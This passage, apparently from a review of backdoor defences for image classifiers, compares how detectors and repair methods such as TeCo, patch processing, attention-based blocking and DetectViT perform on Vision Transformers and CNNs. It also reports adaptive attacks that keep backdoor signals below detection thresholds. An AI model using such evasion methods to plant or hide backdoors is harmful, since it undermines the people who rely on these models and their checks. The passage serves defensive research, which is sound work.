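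On GTSRB, IEU did worse than I-BAU, with an average ASR of 12.01% and a clean accuracy of 84.93%, and it failed completely against SSBA. Clean traffic signs are so easy to learn that the small model was confident about many of them too. Giving the small model two layers instead of one caused the same problem on CIFAR-10, reducing clean accuracy under the white square attack from 98.19% to 56.09%. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 brought it back to 97.65%. IEU was also weaker against the WaNet warp on CIFAR-10, cutting ASR only from 72.81% to 26.01%.

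Li also applied IEU to other networks, including two CNNs, and kept the one-layer ViT as the filter. Averaged over four attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR was below 2.5% on each of five transformers, 5.1% on ResNet-18 and 8.2% on VGG-11. This reverses the usual pattern, since a defence designed on a ViT lost some of its effect on CNNs. The differences are small, but they suggest that defences tend to work best on the kind of network their designers used.

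Li relies on *Towards Reliable Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2024), by Mo, Wu and colleagues, for the broader claim that CNN defences fail on ViTs. Li says their tables show that defences modified to run on several kinds of ViT still leave a high ASR, a low clean accuracy or both, but quotes no figures. Mo and colleagues also recommend that RNP, a pruning defence, mask the outputs of a ViT's linear layers instead of its normalisation layers, so the choice of adaptation evidently matters. Li followed this advice and still could not get RNP to work, which may be due to either the defence or the implementation.

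### Defences can fail between two CNNs

If a defence works on a CNN but fails on a ViT, that is weaker evidence that the architecture is the cause when the defence also fails on another CNN. TeCo, a prediction-time detector introduced in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a good example. It needs only the model's predicted label, so it depends very little on the network's internals.

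The defender corrupts an incoming image in several ways, such as adding blur or noise, and increases the severity of each corruption until the predicted label changes. TeCo's score is the spread of these severities across corruption types. In an invented example, a clean image's label changes at severities 3, 3, 4 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.4. A triggered image's label might change at 1, 5, 5 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2, because some corruptions destroy the trigger at low severity and others hardly affect it.

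Guan, Liang and He (2024) report in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* that TeCo fails on some architectures, including VGG. Their own defence picks out the triggered images in a batch of 100, then uses them to decide which neurons to prune. They tested it with two detectors, TeCo and their own DDP, which prunes the neurons that an image activates most and checks how many predictions change. The table gives the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

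| Defence | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.18% | 85.40% |
| Fine-Pruning | 66.09% | 83.11% |
| ANP | 12.65% | no result |
| Repair with TeCo | 1.55% | 65.59% |
| Repair with DDP | 2.32% | 2.64% |

With TeCo, the repair worked almost perfectly on one CNN but mostly failed on VGG19, where it left an ASR above 80% for five of the seven attacks and worked well only against WaNet. The version with DDP worked on both networks, so the failure came from the detector rather than the pruning. Guan and colleagues had an interest in showing TeCo's weaknesses, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 64 points. ANP has no result on this VGG19, possibly because the network lacks batch normalisation.

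Some prediction-time defences work on ViTs. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024) proposes blocking the part of an image that most influences the prediction and classifying the image again. In Li's tests on CIFAR-10, blacking out one 30 × 30-pixel square cut the ASR of the BadNets grid from 100% to 12.61%, compared with 91.84% after I-BAU and 100% after ABL. Against the Blended overlay, the ASR stayed at 99.99% because a single square covers only a small part of a trigger that fills the image.

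## Do defences built for Vision Transformers do better?

If the older defences fail on ViTs because of the architecture, a defence that relies on patches or attention should work on a ViT but not on a CNN. Few such defences exist. In 2024, *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* named only two notable examples for image classifiers: patch processing, and blocking the part of the image that most influences the prediction. Their designers also ran both on CNNs.

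### Dropping and shuffling patches

Patch processing, a defence by Doan and colleagues, screens images at prediction time. The defender divides the image into a grid of squares, which need not match the ViT's own patches, and alters it in two ways before the model adds position vectors to its tokens. PatchDrop removes some squares at random, while PatchShuffle keeps all the squares but rearranges them.

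PatchDrop targets patch triggers. A ViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB fell only slightly when almost half of each image was removed, but removing the one square that holds the trigger can be enough to restore the true class. Suppose the trigger lies inside one square of a 64-square grid, and the defender drops six random squares in each trial. Each trial has a 6/64 (about 9%) chance of removing the trigger, and the chance of removing it at least once in 20 trials is 86%. When the trigger is removed, the predicted label changes, while a clean image will usually keep its label throughout.

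Dropping a few squares leaves most of a distributed trigger in place, so PatchShuffle scrambles the squares instead and flags images whose label rarely changes. Scrambling destroys the shape of the stop sign, so the label of a clean image changes often. Doan and colleagues tested this with ReFool, an attack that overlays a faint reflection. Shuffling sharply reduced the ViT's clean accuracy but only slightly reduced the ASR. They suggest that a ViT learns to recognise such a trigger wherever its pieces end up.

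To turn this into a rule, the defender runs a fixed number of random PatchDrop trials and PatchShuffle trials on each image, and counts how many of each change the predicted label. Call these counts $n_{\text{drop}}$ and $n_{\text{shuffle}}$. The defender also computes them for a set of fewer than 1,000 clean images, and flags an image if its $n_{\text{drop}}$ is above the 90th percentile for the clean set or its $n_{\text{shuffle}}$ is below the 10th. Since either condition is enough, the defender doesn't need to know which kind of trigger to expect.

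### Patch processing on convolutional networks

Doan and colleagues applied the method to the set in which they had pretrained every network on ImageNet-21k, so pretraining cannot explain the differences. Each cell in the table gives the share of triggered images that the method flagged, followed by the share of clean images that it flagged by mistake.

| Attack and dataset | ViT | ResNet18 | BiT |
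|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% / 0.5% | 88.8% / 10.7% | 90.0% / 12.3% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.9% / 1.2% | 93.8% / 10.0% | 93.9% / 7.1% |
| BadNets, Tiny ImageNet | 95.8% / 35.3% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.6% / 57.4% |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 16.8% | 48.9% / 10.7% | 79.1% / 33.1% |
| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.1% / 4.4% | 80.2% / 3.4% | 83.3% / 7.9% |
| ReFool, Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% / 12.3% | 12.0% / 4.0% | 5.1% / 1.1% |

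The prediction holds only in part. Against the patch trigger, the method caught about as many triggered images on these CNNs as on the ViT, but raised more false alarms on the CNNs. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the false alarms, since BiT was almost as accurate as the ViT on CIFAR-10 (98.5% against 98.9%). Against ReFool, the method worked much better on the ViT than on the CNNs for Tiny ImageNet, but almost no better for GTSRB.

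The false alarm rates on Tiny ImageNet are also hard to reconcile with the rule. Each threshold should flag at most about 10% of clean images, so the two together should flag at most about 20%, yet the method flagged 35% of clean images on the ViT and 57% on BiT. Doan and colleagues do not explain this.

They also used the method to clean a poisoned training set, by training a network briefly, discarding the images it flagged and training again. This brought the ASR of the patch trigger on Tiny ImageNet down to about 0.5% on the ViT and on two CNNs, ResNet18 and BiT, so a defence built for ViTs also removed this backdoor from CNNs. The ViT lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy and BiT lost 8.7, presumably because the filter discarded many more of BiT's clean images.

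### Blocking the most influential region

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, proposed the blocking defence. Its first step is to find which patches led to the prediction. The attention weights of a single layer are not enough, because a token in a late layer already holds information that it took from other tokens earlier. Attention rollout therefore multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, adding the identity matrix $I$ to each to account for the residual connection. In outline, the gradient version used here computes

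$$R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(l)}\propto I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}G^{(l,h)}\odot A^{(l,h)}$$

where $A^{(l,h)}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $G^{(l,h)}$ holds the gradients of the predicted class's score with respect to them. The gradients make the map specific to that class. The row of $R$ for the class token gives one score per patch. The defender blacks out a small square where the scores are highest and classifies the image again.

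*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, the published version of this work, tested the defence on ImageNet with a 30 × 30 pixel trigger and a block of the same size. In the main attack, the poisoned images have correct labels and do not show the trigger. The researchers added 600 of these images, about 0.05% of the training set, and trained only the last layer of each pretrained network.

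They measured how well the block covered the trigger by dividing the area the two squares share by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1, and two squares of this size offset by ten pixels score 0.5. For CNNs, they used Grad-CAM, a standard method that builds a coarse map from a convolutional layer. The table also includes CaiT, a deeper variant of the ViT, and PatchConv, a convolutional network that replaces the final averaging of its channels with attention.

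| Network | Overlap | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | 0.039 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |

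This is much closer to the predicted pattern. Blocking cut the ASR by 45 points on ViT-Base and by 51 on CaiT, but it didn't help on the two ResNets and lowered their clean accuracy by over ten points. On ViT-Base, recovered accuracy rose from 21.4% to 66.0%, so the model again assigned most of the images to their true class.

The PatchConv row is the most informative. PatchConv is mainly convolutional, and its ASR before the defence was close to that of the ResNets, yet blocking worked on it. Attention at the end of the network seems to be enough for the defence to find the trigger, which means that convolutions themselves do not prevent blocking from working.

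The defence has drawbacks on ViTs too. It needs two passes through the network for every image, and the defender has to guess the size of the trigger. The guess need not be exact. On ViT-Base, every block size from 10 to 70 pixels lowered the ASR, though the true size of 30 worked best. The defence also lowers clean accuracy, because it blacks out important parts of ordinary images. Hiding the most influential region during training as well reduced this loss, because the ViT learned to manage without it. The ASR after the defence fell from 16.4% to 12.6%, and accuracy on clean images of the attacked classes rose from 73.2% to 76.4%.

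Self-attention exposes the trigger, but it may also help the attack succeed. In one experiment, replacing self-attention in a small ViT with fixed mixing between patches reduced the average attack success rate over three attacks from 50.9% to 37.4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy by 5.5 points.

### Is the explanation method to blame?

The comparison uses one explanation method for transformers and another for CNNs, so Grad-CAM might be worse at finding triggers. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* tests this on ResNet18, where the ASR was 41.8% without a defence. After blocking, it was 42.6% with Grad-CAM, and 42.2% and 43.2% with two other CNN methods, Score-CAM and FullGrad. The paper concludes that the difference is due to the architecture.

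Testing three methods on one small CNN under one attack provides too little evidence to prove that claim. The main paper cites earlier work in which explanation maps located triggers in CNNs under BadNets, an attack that leaves the trigger visible in the poisoned training images. The failure may therefore depend on the hidden-trigger attack as well as the network.

In the ViT test, the experimenters trained only the last layer, so the attention that picked out the trigger came from ordinary pretraining on clean images. The test may show that a ViT's attention goes readily to a conspicuous square, but may not show much about how a ViT stores a backdoor. The distinction hardly matters to a defender facing a patch trigger, and blocking also worked well against the BadNets grid when Li tested it on a fine-tuned ViT.

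Blocking is weak when the trigger is not a conspicuous square. On ViT-Base, blocking lowered the ASR of the WaNet warp from 41.8% to 36.0%, while blocking a random region lowered it to 39.6%. Against a Hello Kitty overlay, blocking lowered the ASR from 86.0% to 65.2%.

### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues propose a detector for ViTs that works best on distributed triggers. It needs no images and takes about a minute per model. It is based on the idea that the early layers of an ordinary ViT are unlikely to push the residual stream directly towards one class, but a backdoor may cause them to do so.

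The final layer of a ViT stores a vector $c_i$ of 768 numbers for each class $i$, and the class's score rises as the class token moves along $c_i$. If $W_l$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream in layer $l$, the entries of $c_i^{T}W_l$ show how strongly each input of that matrix pushes towards class $i$. The detector adds up the large ones over the first few layers:

$$s_i=\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\big|(c_i^{T}W_l)_j\big|\ \mathbf{1}\Big[\big|(c_i^{T}W_l)_j\big|>t\Big]$$

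where $t$ is a threshold. (The formula in the paper counts these entries, while its text adds their values.) The detector then compares the highest score with the second highest:

$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{std},\,t)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. A model with $Z$ above 3 counts as backdoored, and the top class is the suspected target. If the top score were 12, the next 3 and the standard deviation 1.5, $Z$ would be 6.

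Like CLP, the detector searches the weights without data, but its test, which multiplies weights directly by the class vectors, suits transformers. A defender could not do this with the early weights of PreAct-ResNet18, because the number of channels changes between layers.

It found WaNet and BPP easily, was often borderline on SSBA, and did not work at all for patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This fits the earlier finding that the signal of faint, image-wide changes reaches the class token sooner than that of static triggers. It therefore complements blocking: the car maker could check the weights once, before installing the model, and use blocking to screen for stickers on the road.

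Karayalçin and colleagues tried many combinations of $t$ and the number of layers, but a defender would have to choose one without knowing the trigger. The paper's main text reports no false-alarm rate for clean models. A positive result shows only that the model is backdoored and which class the backdoor targets, so the company would still have to repair or replace the model.

### Comparing attention heads

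*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defence, shows that attention can reveal some distributed triggers after all. It compares a ViT's attention heads with one another. On a clean image, the heads focus on different places but concentrate their attention to a similar degree. A prominent patch trigger draws nearly all the heads to the same spot. A faint overlay affects them unevenly, so some heads focus narrowly while others spread their attention out.

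The detector measures both effects. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $a^{(l,h)}$ be the shares of the class token's attention that go to each patch. The two scores are

$$S_{\text{cons}}=\max_l\ \operatorname*{mean}_{h<h'}\ \cos\!\big(a^{(l,h)},a^{(l,h')}\big),\qquad S_{\text{var}}=\max_l\ \operatorname*{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_i a_i^{(l,h)}\log a_i^{(l,h)}\Big)$$

The first score is high when the heads in some layer attend to similar patches. The second is high when heads differ widely in the entropy of their attention, which is zero for a head that attends to a single patch and about 5.3 for one that attends equally to 196. The defender computes both scores on 128 clean images, which may come from an unrelated dataset, and flags any image with either score more than three standard deviations above the clean mean.

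Huang and colleagues compared DetectViT with five other detectors on the same transformers. For three of those five, the table gives averages over the eight attacks on classifiers, calculated from Huang and colleagues' results. Scale-Up multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the label changes, so, like TeCo, it could run on any classifier.

| Detector | Triggered images caught | Caught under worst attack | False alarms |
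|---|---|---|---|
| DetectViT | 96.5% | 90.8% | 4.0% |
| Patch processing | 76.8% | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Scale-Up | 81.9% | 47.2% | 24.6% |
| TeCo | 64.2% | 12.1% | 53.8% |

Designing a defence for ViTs evidently doesn't guarantee that it will work better on them. Patch processing did no better than Scale-Up, and it missed every triggered image under LC, the attack that leaves all labels unchanged. Many of its false alarms are due to its thresholds, which allow a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. But the two methods also perform about equally on a measure that doesn't depend on thresholds, the chance that a method rates a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one. That chance was 0.80 for patch processing, 0.81 for Scale-Up and 0.98 for DetectViT. DetectViT is also much faster than patch processing, taking about 0.01 seconds per image against 0.7, because it needs only one pass through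 the model.

The ninth attack made an image-captioning model mention an aeroplane whenever a faint overlay covered the picture. DetectViT caught 96% of the triggered images, all through differences in focus and none through the score for agreement between heads.

The choice of attacks makes these results limited evidence about the gap. None of the nine attacks is BadNets, the plain Blended overlay or WaNet, so the results can't be compared with most of the CNN results. The nine do include the low-frequency attack LF, but it hardly worked on BackdoorBench's ViTs. Huang and colleagues took their LF code from BackdoorBench and do not report how often the attack succeeded on their own ViT, so the 93% of LF images that DetectViT caught may include many that would have done no harm.

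Another of the attacks puts the backdoor in the final classification layer and leaves the rest of the ViT unmodified. DetectViT still caught 90.8% of the triggered images, so in this attack at least, it was responding to a visually prominent trigger and not to a change in how the ViT handles attention. DetectViT also needs a class token, so it can't be used on Swin, which doesn't have one.

### Attackers who know the defence

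An attacker who controls training can try to keep the signals that a defence measures within their normal range. Huang and colleagues tested this by penalising their two scores while planting the backdoors. In one classifier, DetectViT still detected every triggered image, and clean accuracy fell from 83% to 41%. In the captioning model, penalising only the score for differences in focus reduced detection from 96% to zero. The ASR fell from 99% to 35%, but caption quality barely changed. An attack that works on a third of images and is never detected is still a serious threat, although Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signals without destroying the attack.

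Patch processing has fared worse in tests by researchers who design attacks. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) report in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* that their attack success rate (ASR) on ViTs was still 72% to 91% across six datasets despite the defence. They suggest that the defender could drop and shuffle only a limited share of the patches without ruining clean accuracy.

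*DF-LoGiT* is one of the few papers to test older and newer defences on the same ViT. Its backdoored DeiT-Small had an ASR of 98.3% when two of the attack's three patches were in the image. Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target class. Patch processing left the ASR at 93.1%, about the same as Fine-Pruning's 92.5%, while blocking reduced it to 14.4%. With all three patches in the image, the ASR after blocking was 98.8%, because blocking covers only one region and the other two patches were enough to trigger the backdoor.

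Everyone who made these comparisons was proposing a defence or an attack. Nobody seems to have published a neutral comparison, although BackdoorBench's ready-made models would be suitable for one.
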